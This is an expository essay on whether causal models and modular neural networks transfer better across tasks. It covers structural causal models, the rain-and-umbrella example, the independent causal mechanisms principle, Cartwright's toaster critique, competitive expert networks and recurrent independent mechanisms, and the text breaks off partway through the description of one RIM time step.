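# Reusable causal mechanisms and modular neural networks: do they transfer better across tasks?

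## Causal models, mechanisms and transfer between tasks

Transfer, in machine learning, means using what a model has learned in one setting to do better in another. For example, a hospital may adopt a classifier trained on another hospital's scans, or a laboratory may move a robot's control software to a new arm. One proposal for improving transfer comes from the study of causation. Its supporters hold that the world runs on many separate processes, most of which stay the same when the setting changes, so a model that stores its knowledge of each process in a separate part should need only a few new parts for a new task. Other researchers think that one large network trained on varied data does as well or better without this division. A third group builds networks from separable parts for engineering reasons and makes no claim about causes. The dispute draws on vocabulary from causal inference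 and neural network design, which is easy to mix up because both fields use the word "module".

### Ordinary training and the limits of its guarantee

Most models come out of a procedure called empirical risk minimization. Schölkopf and von Kügelgen (2022), in *From Statistical to Causal Learning*, give the textbook version. The learner has m examples, each a pair of an input x and a correct output y, and a loss function that scores how wrong a prediction is. It then picks, from some class of functions, the f with the smallest average loss on those examples:

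R(f) = (1/m) × [loss(f(x₁), y₁) + … + loss(f(xₘ), yₘ)]

If the examples come from several sources, the learner pools them and minimizes the average error over the pool. The goal is a low error on future data, which nobody can compute in advance. According to statistical theory, the error on the pool is a good estimate of the error on future data if the class of functions is not too rich for the amount of data and all examples, past and future, come independently from the same distribution.

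Transfer violates the second condition. A vision system that recognizes cows reliably may miss a cow on a beach because its training photographs rarely showed cows on beaches. A *domain* is a setting with its own data distribution, such as a hospital, a region or a population. The theory behind ordinary training provides no guarantee for domains missing from the training data.

### Seeing and doing

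A model trained in this way captures which things occur together. *Causal Foundation Models* (Stith, Rahmani and Cresswell, 2026) repeats a familiar example. European regions with more storks have higher birth rates, so a count of storks predicts births quite well, but importing storks would not raise the birth rate. Schölkopf and von Kügelgen give another example, in which the activity of two genes correlates equally strongly with a trait. Gene A directly causes the trait, while gene B only shares a common cause with it. Knocking out gene A therefore weakens the trait, but knocking out gene B has no effect on it. An unmeasured common cause of this sort is called a *hidden confounder*. Both genes are equally good inputs for predicting the trait in unaltered organisms, so causal knowledge starts to matter only when something changes.

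A *structural causal model* makes the distinction exact. It consists of one equation for each variable:

Xᵢ := fᵢ(PAᵢ, Uᵢ)

Here PAᵢ stands for the direct causes of Xᵢ (its "parents"), and Uᵢ is noise that covers everything the model leaves unexplained. The sign := marks an assignment, meaning that the right-hand side produces the left-hand side, so the equation can't be rearranged to make the effect produce the cause. Each equation describes a *mechanism*, a process in the world that produces one variable from its direct causes. Drawing an arrow from each direct cause to its effect gives the causal graph. Researchers usually assume that the noise terms are independent of one another. This rules out hidden confounders, because an unmeasured cause of two variables would make their noise terms dependent.

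An *intervention* changes one or a few of these equations and leaves the others unchanged. In *Towards Causal Representation Learning*, Schölkopf, Locatello and colleagues (2021) distinguish hard interventions, which fix a variable at a constant and so cut it off from its causes, from soft ones, which alter the function or the noise. The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced the notation do(X = x) for hard interventions. Stith and colleagues illustrate why the separate notation is needed with an example in which doctors give an intensive treatment only to high-risk patients. Outcomes among the treated patients then reflect both how ill they were and what the treatment did, whereas do(treatment) describes what would happen if low-risk patients received it too.

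### Rain and umbrellas

In *A Meta-Transfer Objective for Learning to Disentangle Causal Mechanisms*, Bengio, Deleu and colleagues (2019) used the example of rain and umbrellas to show how causal structure might help a learner. In a version with invented numbers, it rains on 20% of days, and a given pedestrian has an umbrella open with probability 0.9 if it rains and 0.1 if it does not. The joint distribution, which gives the probability of each combination, is then 0.18 for rain with an umbrella, 0.02 for rain without one, 0.08 for an umbrella on a dry day and 0.72 for neither.

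A learner can store that distribution as a product of two factors, and there are two ways to do it:

P(rain, umbrella) = P(rain) × P(umbrella | rain)

P(rain, umbrella) = P(umbrella) × P(rain | umbrella)

The top line is the *causal factorization*, which goes from cause to effect, and the bottom line is the *anticausal* one, which goes from effect to cause. Each needs three numbers and reproduces the four joint probabilities exactly, so observing more days of the same weather will never favor one over the other. Bengio and colleagues point out that the two models also perform equally well on fresh data from the same distribution.

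Then the wet season arrives and the chance of rain rises from 0.2 to 0.6, while people's habits with umbrellas stay the same.

| Factorization | Stored number | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | Probability of rain | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| Causal | Umbrella, given rain | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Causal | Umbrella, given no rain | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Anticausal | Probability of an umbrella | 0.26 | 0.58 |
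| Anticausal | Rain, given an umbrella | 0.69 | 0.93 |
| Anticausal | Rain, given no umbrella | 0.03 | 0.14 |

When the probability of rain rises from 0.2 to 0.6, the causal learner has to replace only that number, while the anticausal learner has to replace three. The probability of an umbrella is still 0.9 when it rains and 0.1 when it doesn't, so the overall probability of an umbrella rises from 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.26 to 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.58. By Bayes' rule, the probability of rain given an umbrella rises from 0.18/0.26 ≈ 0.69 to 0.54/0.58 ≈ 0.93, and the probability of rain given no umbrella rises from 0.02/0.74 ≈ 0.03 to 0.06/0.42 ≈ 0.14.

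The gap widens with the size of the problem. If cause and effect can each take N values, Bengio and colleagues count N − 1 numbers to re-estimate in the causal model after a change in the cause, against N² − 1 in the other model. For N = 10, that is 9 against 99. But the advantage depends heavily on what changes. If umbrella habits had changed instead of the weather, the causal learner would have had to re-estimate the whole table of habits, which has 90 numbers at N = 10. That would save only 9 numbers out of 99, which is weak support for a theory of learning.

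The same example shows the difference between seeing and doing. Suppose a shop gives every pedestrian an umbrella and persuades them all to open it. In the dry season, the chance of rain is still 0.2, but a forecaster who relied on P(rain | umbrella) would estimate it at 0.69.

With more variables, the causal factorization becomes a product with one factor per mechanism, P(X₁, …, Xₙ) = P(X₁ | PA₁) × … × P(Xₙ | PAₙ). Any other ordering of the variables also gives a valid product, but its factors generally mix several mechanisms, and researchers call such a product *entangled*. Schölkopf, Locatello and their co-authors give the example of weather stations in Austria and Switzerland. The two countries' stations cover different ranges of altitude, so the joint distributions of altitude and temperature differ, but the way altitude affects temperature should be nearly the same in both. They derive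 the *sparse mechanism shift* hypothesis from the *independent causal mechanisms principle*, which holds that mechanisms do not inform or influence one another. The hypothesis is that small changes in a distribution usually affect only a few causal factors. This is an empirical conjecture that researchers now build into their models as an assumption. For example, *Discrete Causal Representations from Heterogeneous Domains* (2026) assigns each mechanism a low prior probability of changing in any new domain.

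The hypothesis also assumes that the learner already has the right variables. In the university lectures *Causal Representation Learning*, Magliacane (2026) gives the example of a robot's finger. When the finger moves, one causal variable changes, but many pixels change in a camera image of the scene. A learner that receives only pixels can't update just a few numbers until it has learned to represent the finger. *Causal representation learning* aims to learn such variables from raw data.

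Much of machine learning predicts causes from effects, but a model used this way can still represent the causal direction. When a program reads a handwritten digit, for example, it infers the writer's intention to write a 7 from the image that the intention caused. In *On Causal and Anticausal Learning*, Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues (2012) recommend modelling the causal direction, from digit to image, and using Bayes' rule to predict the digit. If 7s then become more common, the learner replaces the digit frequencies and recomputes. Similarly, to infer rain from umbrellas in the wet season, a causal learner changes the prior probability of rain from 0.2 to 0.6 and calculates that the probability of rain given umbrellas is 0.93.

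### Three kinds of transfer

Papers that report "better transfer" may be measuring quite different abilities, and success at one is weak evidence about the rest.

Using a model in a new domain without further training is usually called **domain generalization**. In the set-up of *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020), the learner has labeled data from several domains but no data, labeled or unlabeled, from the test domain. (If it also has unlabeled inputs from the test domain, the problem is domain adaptation, which is easier.) Without data from the test domain, the learner has to assume that something stays constant across domains. Many methods therefore look for an *invariant predictor*, one whose relation between inputs and outcome is the same in every domain. In a clean test of this kind, *I Act Therefore I Am* (2026) trained models on recordings of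 three types of robot, froze every parameter, and measured how well the models predicted the behavior of two other types.

It has become harder to know whether a domain is new to a model. *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* (2025) warns that data leakage often compromises tests on unseen domains for large pretrained models like CLIP, which links images with text, because the pretraining data may have included those domains.

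**Adaptation from a few examples.** The model updates on a little data from the new setting, and the measure is how fast it improves. The umbrella arithmetic applies most directly to this case. A model with fewer numbers to re-estimate should need fewer examples, and any advantage has to show up early, because both factorizations converge to the same distribution given plenty of new data.

The boundary with the previous kind has blurred since large pretrained networks arrived. The causal foundation models that Stith and colleagues describe are trained once, on simulated tasks from a wide range of data-generating processes. Given a new dataset, such a model takes labeled examples as part of its input and estimates the effect of a treatment. It uses new examples, as in adaptation, but its parameters do not change.

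Researchers call successful recombination of known components *compositional generalization*. In an example from *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization* (2026), a learner that has practiced "jump twice after run" and "run and turn left" must carry out "jump twice and turn left". *Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization* (2025) formally requires that the test combinations have zero probability in training. A small blue cube, for example, might appear only in the test. Good performance on familiar combinations does not reliably predict performance on new ones. *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* (2025) reports accuracy drops of 60–80% on unseen combinations for models that were perfect on the combinations in their training data.

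In recombination, every component can stay unchanged while only the grouping is new. An argument based on how many mechanisms have changed therefore barely applies. Anyone who expects causal structure to help with recombination needs a further argument about how the components fit together.

### Modules, routers and monolithic networks

A *module* is a part of a learned model with its own parameters that engineers can use, change or replace separately. *Modular Deep Learning* (Pfeiffer, Ruder and colleagues, 2023) describes a modular network as a set of modules, a routing function, or *router*, that selects which modules handle a given input, and an aggregation function that combines their outputs. Engineers may fix the routing by hand or let the network learn it. Hard routing activates only some of the modules, while soft routing runs all of them and weights their outputs. A *monolithic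 network* has no built-in division into modules, so training alone determines which parts do what.

*Is a Modular Architecture Enough?* (Mittal, Bengio and Lajoie, 2022) compares monolithic and modular networks on artificial data for which the right answer is known. Each example includes a context c that selects a rule. In the simplest illustration, the inputs are 1 and 2, and the correct output is 3 if c selects addition and 2 if it selects multiplication. The monolithic network computes its answer as a single function of inputs and context, ŷ = f(x, c). In the modular network, each module m produces its own answer ŷₘ and a weight pₘ, and the output is the weighted sum p₁ŷ₁ + p₂ŷ₂ + …. Ideally, one module would learn addition and another multiplication, but the architecture does not enforce this, and a single module may learn both while another goes unused. The paper therefore uses "rule"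 for the process that generates the data and "module" for the part of the network.

The claim that causal structure helps transfer is therefore separate from the claim that modular architecture does. Pfeiffer and colleagues describe a system that parses sentences in Guaraní, a South American language for which no annotated parsing data existed, by combining a module for the language with a module for parsing. This is a good example of recombination, but its success doesn't depend on whether "Guaraní" is a causal mechanism. Conversely, a causal foundation model can estimate a treatment's effect without a separate module for each mechanism in the data.

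The three views differ on questions that experiments can at least partly settle. One is whether changes between real settings usually affect only a few mechanisms, and whether a causal model then adapts faster. *An Analysis of the Adaptation Speed of Causal Models* (2020) proves an advantage when the cause changes, but not always when the effect does. Another is whether predictors based on causes hold up better in new domains than empirical risk minimization, which Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz found no rival method could beat once they tuned it carefully. It is also unclear whether a learner can recover causal variables from images, since Magliacane notes that infinitely many solutions fit the data unless one adds assumptions. A fourth question is whether the modules of a trained network come to match the mechanisms behind its data, and whether it matters for transfer if they do not. The last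 is whether recombination requires modules. In *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation* (2025), a modular network handled new combinations that a fully connected one could not. *Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?* (2026) instead traces success mainly to how many distinct combinations the training data cover, which leaves open whether a monolithic network with varied enough data would develop reusable parts by itself.

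## The case for storing knowledge as independent causal mechanisms

In the umbrella example, the causal learner replaced a single number because only the weather had changed. Bernhard Schölkopf, Dominik Janzing, Jonas Peters and Yoshua Bengio, the researchers most closely associated with the causal view, expect most changes in the world to be similarly limited, so they want a separate module for each mechanism. This view of how the world changes comes from economics and is much older than machine learning.

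### Autonomy in economics

In 1944, the Norwegian economist Trygve Haavelmo used a car to explain why some relations survive changes that break others. By driving on a flat, dry road, someone could measure very accurately how the car's top speed depends on the position of the gas pedal. That relation would break down as soon as any working part of the car changed, but the laws of friction and thermodynamics behind it would still hold. Haavelmo called relations that survive such changes autonomous. Economists cared about this because a government that changes a tax needs to know which relations in its economic model will still hold afterward.

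In their 2021 review, Schölkopf and colleagues trace their principle back to this work. They cite the economist John Aldrich, who argued in a 1989 history of the idea that the most basic question about any relation is how autonomous it is. They also cite a criterion that the historian of economics Kevin Hoover credits to Herbert Simon, which holds that the true causal order is the one that stays the same under the right sort of intervention. Simon had a related idea that most complex systems are *nearly decomposable*, meaning that their elements interact strongly within each part and only weakly across parts. Heat, for example, evens out quickly within a room and slowly between rooms, so over a short period an engineer can treat each room as almost independent of the others. The later principle is stricter than near-decomposability, which is a matter of degree.

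That principle took shape in work on inferring causes from data. In *Causal inference using the algorithmic Markov condition* (2008; journal version 2010), Janzing and Schölkopf assumed that "nature chooses" the conditional distribution of each variable independently of the others. In 2012, Schölkopf and colleagues applied the assumption to prediction, using the example of gene splicing, in which cells cut and rejoin genetic transcripts. The splicing mechanism is plausibly much the same in different species, although the genomes it works on differ. A 2017 textbook by Peters, Janzing and Schölkopf made the principle standard.

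### What the principle claims

Schölkopf and von Kügelgen state the *independent causal mechanisms principle* as follows. The process that generates a system's variables consists of autonomous mechanisms that do not inform or influence one another. In terms of probability, this means that the conditional distribution of each variable given its direct causes does not inform or influence the other conditional distributions. They split this into two claims:

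- **Influence:** changing one mechanism, P(Xᵢ | PAᵢ), does not change any other mechanism, P(Xⱼ | PAⱼ).
- **Information:** knowing one mechanism tells you nothing about another.

The mechanisms are independent of each other even when the variables are not. Altitude and temperature are strongly dependent, since high places are cold. But the distribution of altitudes among weather stations is independent of the physical process that makes high places cold. A list of station altitudes, however long, gives no information about how many degrees the temperature falls per kilometer of height.

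This breaks the symmetry between cause and effect. Suppose a cause X is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and its effect is Y = X². The distribution of X contains no information about the squaring, but the values of Y bunch up near zero because of it. A tenth of the X values lie below 0.1, so a tenth of the Y values lie below 0.01. The density of Y is 1/(2√y), which is also the slope of the inverse function, x = √y. Someone who knew only the distribution of Y could therefore read off that slope. Schölkopf and von Kügelgen describe a more general result. For any increasing function on this range other than Y = X, if the distribution of the cause is uncorrelated with the function's slope, then the distribution of the effect depends on the slope of the inverse.

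One of the two claims can hold without the other. *Causality in the human niche* (2025) treats them as separate principles and questions whether the information claim is always useful, because similar objects share causal properties. Someone who has seen one wine glass shatter knows a good deal about other wine glasses. A learner that applied the information claim literally and stored a separate mechanism for each glass would have to study every glass from scratch. Supporters could reply that all the glasses share one mechanism, so the model should store it only once. That seems right, but the principle doesn't specify which objects share a mechanism, and a learner has to work this out before it can reuse anything.

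### The algorithmic version

It is not obvious what "information" means when it concerns two mechanisms, since a mechanism is not a random quantity. Janzing and Schölkopf's answer uses *Kolmogorov complexity*. The Kolmogorov complexity K(s) of a string of symbols s is the length of the shortest computer program that prints it. Two strings are algorithmically independent if printing both takes about as long a program as printing each separately:

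K(a, b) ≈ K(a) + K(b)

This definition works for single objects as well as for large samples. Janzing and Schölkopf give the example of two similar texts. If the texts share long, distinctive passages, a program that prints both can store those passages once, and a reader suspects that one author copied from the other or that both copied from a third. Shared passages that anyone might have written are not evidence of copying.

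To apply the idea to mechanisms, one writes each conditional distribution as a string. The postulate, as *Justifying additive-noise-model based causal discovery via algorithmic information theory* (2009) formulates it, is that the shortest description of the joint distribution consists of separate descriptions of the conditionals:

K(P(X₁, …, Xₙ)) ≈ K(P(X₁ | PA₁)) + … + K(P(Xₙ | PAₙ))

A case that Janzing and Schölkopf use shows how the direction comes to matter. A switch X has two positions, +1 and −1, and spends half its time in each. A measurement Y follows a bell curve of width σ, centered on μ + λ when the switch is at +1 and on μ − λ when it is at −1. In the causal direction, a learner stores the number one half for the switch and the numbers μ, λ and σ for the measurement. Knowing the one half does not help with the other three. In the anticausal direction, the learner begins with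 the overall distribution of Y, which has two humps if λ is large enough and whose shape depends on μ, λ and σ. It then stores the probability that the switch was at +1 given a reading y, which by Bayes' rule is

P(X = +1 | y) = 1 / (1 + exp(−2λ(y − μ)/σ²))

The same numbers appear again. Once the learner has described the distribution of Y, it only has to specify which hump belongs to which switch position. Describing the two anticausal factors separately would therefore repeat the same information, and in this sense the factors "inform" each other.

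This suggests finding causes by choosing the factorization with the smallest Kolmogorov complexity, a rule given in *Formally Justifying MDL-based Inference of Cause and Effect* (2021). Nobody can follow the rule exactly, because no program can compute Kolmogorov complexity in general, so Janzing and Schölkopf propose computable substitutes. *Justifying additive-noise-model based causal discovery via algorithmic information theory* adds that it is hard to give the postulate empirical content, partly because nobody ever knows a joint distribution completely.

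Schölkopf and von Kügelgen link the principle of independent causal mechanisms to physics. When an orderly beam of light scatters off an object, the outgoing light carries information about the object that the incoming light did not. If the initial state of a physical system is algorithmically independent of the laws that govern its motion, the complexity of the state cannot fall over time. If complexity measures entropy, this is the second law of thermodynamics. The derivation makes the principle look less like a convenience invented for machine learning, but it falls far short of showing that the principle applies to the differences between two hospitals.

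### From the principle to transfer

Schölkopf and colleagues regard any real distribution as a product of mechanisms. If two domains differ, at least one mechanism must differ, and by the influence claim, this change does not change the others. They add the sparse mechanism shift hypothesis, which holds that usually only a few mechanisms change at once.

I would put the weakest joint of the argument here, between the principle and the hypothesis.

 

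The influence claim means that a change in one mechanism does not force a change in another, but many mechanisms can still change at once for separate reasons. Suppose a system has 20 mechanisms, each of which may differ independently between two hospitals. If each has a 5% chance of differing, one mechanism changes on average; if the chance is 50%, ten do. Both cases satisfy the principle, but only the first is sparse. *Identifying Structural Biases from Causal Mechanism Shifts* (2026) therefore makes sparse and independent shifts an explicit assumption.

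If shifts are sparse, a model with one module per mechanism can reuse most of its modules in a new domain and should need fewer examples there, though how many fewer depends on which mechanism changed. A module can still be inaccurate in the new domain even if its mechanism is unchanged. Schölkopf and colleagues warned in 2012 that a learner with limited data may settle on a simple function that fits well only where it has seen many inputs. A module trained on Dutch weather stations could be badly wrong about temperatures at 3,000 meters, although the physics is the same.

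Storing mechanisms separately can also save space. If five domains have ten mechanisms each, and the last four domains each differ from the first in one mechanism, a learner that stores mechanisms separately needs 10 + 4 = 14 descriptions. A learner that stores an entangled factorization may need close to 50, because changing one mechanism can alter most of the factors.

However, a model can achieve this saving without having causal modules. In the switch example, the anticausal factors take up more space only if the learner describes them separately. A program that describes them together can store μ, λ and σ once and calculate both factors from them. Similarly, a monolithic network might store what its domains have in common without keeping it in separate parts. *The Information-Theoretic Imperative* (2025) relies on two empirical premises to get from compression to causes: many natural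 systems divide into roughly autonomous mechanisms, and the environment supplies changes that resemble targeted interventions. Without such changes, compression still favors whatever stays constant, which may be a stable confounder or a symmetry.

Schölkopf and colleagues also argue that animals, with limited brains and few examples of each task, need to re-use and *re-purpose* modules, as do battery-powered devices, which face similar limits. Re-using a module means applying it to the same mechanism in a new domain, as when a model of altitude and temperature moves from Austria to Switzerland. Re-purposing means giving a module a new job, perhaps after some further training, much as evolution has put existing brain regions to new uses. Their main example is daylight, which varies in brightness by several orders of magnitude. A visual system does better to correct for brightness once and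 send the corrected image to a single face recognizer than to build a separate recognizer for every lighting condition. The same correction could also be used for reading or finding fruit.

Such a module only has to play a role in the model that corresponds to the role of lighting in the world. Schölkopf and colleagues accept that it need not have anything to do with the physics of brightness. This loose requirement makes the causal view more plausible, but also harder to distinguish from ordinary engineering, since a designer with no interest in causes might well add the same brightness correction.

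They also consider the obvious alternative of training one huge network on every kind of change. They reply that nobody can check in advance whether the training data are varied enough, and that a learner that ignores a true assumption should do worse than one that uses it. This reply depends on their assumption, which some philosophers of science reject.

### Cartwright's toaster

The philosopher Nancy Cartwright is the best-known critic of the claim that causation requires separately adjustable parts. In *Modularity*, Cartwright (2001) describes a well-made toaster in which a lever, once released, pushes up the rack that holds the toast and also breaks the electrical circuit. The lever causes the rack to move, but because the two are bolted together, nothing can move the rack without moving the lever while the toaster stays intact. She also imagines a bomb that nobody can defuse, and a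 separate device sealed in a vacuum, where nobody can get through the cover to affect one part without affecting them all. If the claim were true, either such devices would be impossible or the events inside them would not be causes and effects, and she finds both conclusions odd.

For Cartwright, the bolts explain why this toaster obeys the causal laws it does, and they are not another cause operating under those laws. One could object that they are a separate cause of the rack's movement, and that someone could undo them. The philosopher Daniel Hausman had made a broader version of this objection. He argued that the complete cause of an event includes every condition that helps or hinders it, and that two effects will rarely share all of these. Cartwright answers that hindering conditions often destroy the relation between cause and effect, whereas the theory needs something that adjusts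 the effect. The helping conditions in a toaster all come from one design, so there is little reason to expect them to vary independently.

She also gives a less contrived example from medicine. Giving patients a drug affects their recovery through both its chemistry and their expectations. Researchers give the control group a placebo to balance the effect of expectations, rather than looking for a way to deliver the drug that leaves expectations unchanged. This lets them learn what the drug does even though they cannot change its chemical effect alone.

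Hausman and his colleague James Woodward defend modularity by appealing to the purpose of causal claims. People want to know causes because they want to change things, and on this view a cause is something one could use to manipulate its effect. In *Independence, invariance and the causal Markov condition*, Hausman and Woodward (1999) connect this view to the *causal Markov condition*, a standard assumption of causal inference that a variable, given its direct causes, is statistically independent of everything except its own effects. They argue that anyone who rejects this condition must also reject the idea that causes can be used to manipulate their effects.

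Cartwright attacked the argument, and Hausman and Woodward conceded that she had exposed gaps in it. They rebuilt the central step in *Modularity and the Causal Markov Condition* (2004). In *Manipulation and the causal Markov condition*, published the same year, they added that violations of the condition would conflict with the widely shared expectation that correlations do not arise spontaneously. Cartwright replied in *From metaphysics to method* (2006) that their proof was invalid. She also argued that its premise differed from the one they had advertised, because it implied that a relation which passes a certain test is causal but did not require that causes can be used to manipulate their effects.

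The dispute bears on transfer less directly than it seems to. Cartwright's 2001 paper distinguishes the claim that every effect has its own separate cause from the claim that one causal law could be replaced while the rest stay the same. Her toaster example argues against the first. The independent causal mechanisms principle is closer to the second, which she sets aside, saying only that she sees no grounds for assuming that the right replacements are always possible. Undoing the toaster's bolts would change how the rack responds to the lever but not how the circuit responds, as the principle predicts. The sealed device is a harder case for the principle.

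A learner also needs much less than Hausman and Woodward set out to prove. It can tolerate exceptions as long as most of the changes it meets are sparse, and no analysis of the concept of causation can show how often that happens. The toaster example suggests that changes are less likely to be sparse when parts share a design, because those parts tend to change together. A manufacturer that brings out a new model may alter the lever, the rack and the circuit at once. The same may be true of hospitals, schools and companies, which people also design and reorganize.

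Another difficulty is that the variables in many practical applications are stand-ins for the true causes, and most have no well-defined intervention that would change only that variable, according to *Causal Discovery Grounding and the Naturalness Assumption* (2026). A postal code, for example, may stand in for income, schooling and pollution, so it is unclear what it would mean to change only the mechanism behind it.

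### Evidence from real data

Researchers can test the information claim with *semi-supervised learning*, in which a model trains on labeled examples and extra inputs that have no labels. The extra inputs improve the model's estimate of how inputs are distributed. If the inputs cause the output, this distribution should contain no information about the mechanism, so the extra inputs should not help. They may help if the output causes the inputs.

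In 2012, Schölkopf and colleagues looked for this pattern in other researchers' published results. They sorted 26 classification datasets by causal direction and examined self-training, in which a classifier learns partly from its own predictions on unlabeled inputs. Self-training brought no significant improvement on the three causal datasets, but it reduced errors on several of the anticausal or confounded ones. They also sorted 31 regression datasets before analyzing them. Unlabeled data reduced the error in all seven anticausal cases (p = 0.0156) and usually made little difference in the nine causal ones (p = 0.65).

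The results fit the prediction, but the samples are small. With seven datasets, 0.0156 is the lowest p-value this two-sided test can produce, and a high p-value from nine datasets is poor evidence that an effect is absent. Sorting the classification datasets was also subjective, and the researchers called the analysis preliminary. *Causal Direction of Data Collection Matters* (2021) extends the prediction to language tasks and adds that models should adapt to new inputs more easily when they predict effects from causes. None of this evidence addresses how many mechanisms change between domains.

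There is less evidence for sparse mechanism shift itself, because researchers mostly assume the hypothesis. Perry, von Kügelgen and Schölkopf (2022), in *Causal Discovery in Heterogeneous Environments Under the Sparse Mechanism Shift Hypothesis*, score candidate causal graphs by how few mechanisms change between environments. They prove that this method identifies the whole graph with high probability if the hypothesis holds. It would be circular to find a graph this way and then cite its small number of changes as support for the hypothesis.

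The most concrete cases come from biology. *On the Identifiability of Causal Graphs with the Invariance Principle* (2025) lists several gene-perturbation and single-cell studies whose models keep the causal mechanisms fixed across environments, but it describes this as a common hypothesis in the field. Laboratory interventions usually target one feature at a time, so if few mechanisms change, that is partly because of how the experiments were designed. These interventions are a poor guide to how much changes when a model moves from one hospital to another.

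Changes are also hard to count outside the laboratory. *Identifying Structural Biases from Causal Mechanism Shifts* distinguishes changes in the mechanisms from changes in the observed data, where a shift in a hidden confounder can make several variables seem to change together. A supporter of the hypothesis can therefore attribute almost any broad change to a hidden variable, which makes it hard to refute. Even if that explanation is right, a learner that sees only the observed variables still has to relearn all of them. In their 2021 review, Schölkopf and colleagues still set future research the goal of finding compelling evidence that causal modules transfer better on real-world tasks.

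## Neural networks built to learn separate mechanisms

Some of the researchers behind the causal view have tried to supply that evidence by building networks meant to learn one module per mechanism. Dividing a network into modules does not guarantee this, so they also restrict the modules, usually by making them compete for inputs or by limiting what they can pass to one another. Most of this work dates from 2015 to 2021 and used small artificial tasks, so it is a poor guide to what current models can do.

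### Experts that compete for images

*Learning Independent Causal Mechanisms* (Parascandolo, Kilbertus and colleagues, 2018) describes the simplest version of the competition. The researchers altered half of the training images in MNIST, a standard collection of small images of handwritten digits, applying one of ten transformations to each. Eight transformations shifted the digit by four pixels in different directions, one inverted the contrast and one added random noise. The learner received the altered images, shuffled together, and a separate set of clean images. The two sets came from different original images, and the altered images were not labelled by transformation.

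The learner had to undo the transformations. It consisted of ten modules, or "experts", each a small convolutional network, which applies the same filters at every position in an image. A further network, the discriminator, scored how much an image looked like a clean digit. Training on an altered image x′ went as follows:

1. Every expert processes x′ and produces its own corrected image, Eⱼ(x′).
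2. The discriminator D scores each corrected image.
3. The expert with the highest score, D(Eⱼ(x′)), wins the image.
4. Training adjusts the winner's parameters to raise its score further and leaves the other experts unchanged.
5. The discriminator trains to tell clean digits from the experts' outputs, including the losing ones.

An expert that happens to be slightly better at removing noise wins the noisy images, trains only on those, and gets better at it. The procedure relies on the mechanisms in the data already being independent, because practice at removing noise does not help an expert shift digits. It never measures whether they are independent.

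In seven of ten runs, each expert learned to undo exactly one transformation. In the other three, one expert handled two transformations and another handled none. Parascandolo and colleagues then passed the corrected images to a classifier trained on ordinary digits. The classifier recognized 40% of the altered digits and about 99% of clean ones. After the experts had trained for 600 steps and seen about a third of the data, its accuracy on the corrected images was close to 99%. With 64 clean images instead of 30,000, accuracy was still 96%.

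The good results depended on how the experts were initialized. Before the competition began, the researchers trained every expert to copy its input, so that they all started out equal. Without this step, only one run in ten gave a reasonable result, because one expert won images of many kinds early on and the others could not catch up. The number of experts also mattered. With six experts for ten transformations, the classifier never got above 72%. With sixteen, six experts won nothing and could be removed. *Learning Causal Mechanisms through Orthogonal Neural Networks* (2023) later argued that competition alone does not make experts different enough, and added a step that forces their outputs to differ.

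To test transfer, Parascandolo and colleagues gave the trained experts characters from Omniglot, a collection of letters from many alphabets. The experts had been trained only on digits, but each applied its usual correction to the new characters. Applying the three matching experts in sequence also recovered a letter that had been shifted, inverted and made noisy, although every training image had undergone only one change. The researchers chose which experts to apply, and they showed these results as sample images without giving an accuracy.

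It is hard to tell how much of this transfer comes from the separate modules. A convolutional network that has learned to shift a digit by four pixels will probably shift a letter in the same way, since its filters respond to small patches of the image. The natural comparison would be a single network that had learned all ten corrections, but the single networks the researchers trained learned only to invert contrast. The largest had about 440,000 parameters, against about 270,000 for the ten experts together, so a lack of capacity does not explain the failure, though poor tuning might. The researchers trained each size once with the settings they had used for the experts, tried a few changes, and acknowledged that more careful tuning could make a single network work.

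The causal view recommends modules that map a clean image to an altered one, but these experts recover the clean image from the altered one. Parascandolo and colleagues thought a forward version was feasible. They left for later the harder case in which several mechanisms act on every example, as lighting and position do in a portrait.

### One time step of a RIM network

In *Recurrent Independent Mechanisms*, Goyal, Lamb and colleagues (2019) extended the competition to data that unfold in time. A recurrent network reads a sequence one input at a time and keeps a hidden state, a list of numbers that summarizes what it has read so far. In the most common kind, the LSTM (long short-term memory), every unit of the hidden state can influence every other. This poorly suits a system such as two balls in a box, which move separately except when they collide. To keep k independent processes apart,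 an ordinary recurrent network would have to learn to set a fraction (k − 1)/k of its recurrent connections to exactly zero, which is five in six connections for six processes.

Their network leaves these connections out from the start. It divides the hidden state among several modules, which they call recurrent independent mechanisms, or RIMs. The name is unfortunate because it uses "mechanisms" for parts of the network as well as for processes in the world, as they admit in a footnote. In this report, "RIMs" refers only to the modules, and it is an open question whether they match any mechanisms in the world.

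At time t, module k has the state hₜ,ₖ. A new input arrives as one or more rows of numbers, for example one row for each region of an image. The network adds a row of zeros, the *null input*, and calls the whole table X. It then uses attention, a method for deciding which of several items to read. Each row of X supplies a key, which the network uses for matching, and a value, which holds the content. The module's state supplies a query:

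query = hₜ,ₖ Wₖ(query)

keys = X W(key)

values = X W(value)

The W's are matrices of learned weights, and each module has a query matrix of its own. Multiplying the query by each key gives a score for each row, and the softmax function turns the scores into positive weights that add up to one. Module k reads the weighted average of the values:

Aₖ = softmax(query × keysᵀ / √d) × values

Here d is the length of a key. The null row is all zeros, so its key and value are zero and its score is always 0. If the only real row has score s, it receives the weight 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ) and the null input receives the rest. For example, if three modules give the input scores of 2, 0 and −1, their weights on it are 0.88, 0.50 and 0.27. In a network that allows two active modules, the first two become active because they put the least weight on the null input.

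The network ranks the modules but sets no minimum score for activation. The designer fixes the number of active modules in advance, so the same number update at every step, even if the input is blank.

Each active module then updates its state with its own recurrent network, whose parameters θₖ no other module shares:

h̃ₜ,ₖ = LSTM(hₜ,ₖ, Aₖ; θₖ)

An inactive module keeps its old state, so hₜ₊₁,ₖ = hₜ,ₖ. Finally, the active modules read from all the modules. This includes the inactive ones, which may hold something from earlier in the sequence that has become useful. The reading is a second round of attention, in which the queries, keys and values all come from the modules' states:

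hₜ₊₁,ₖ = h̃ₜ,ₖ + softmax(Qₖ × Kᵀ / √d) × V

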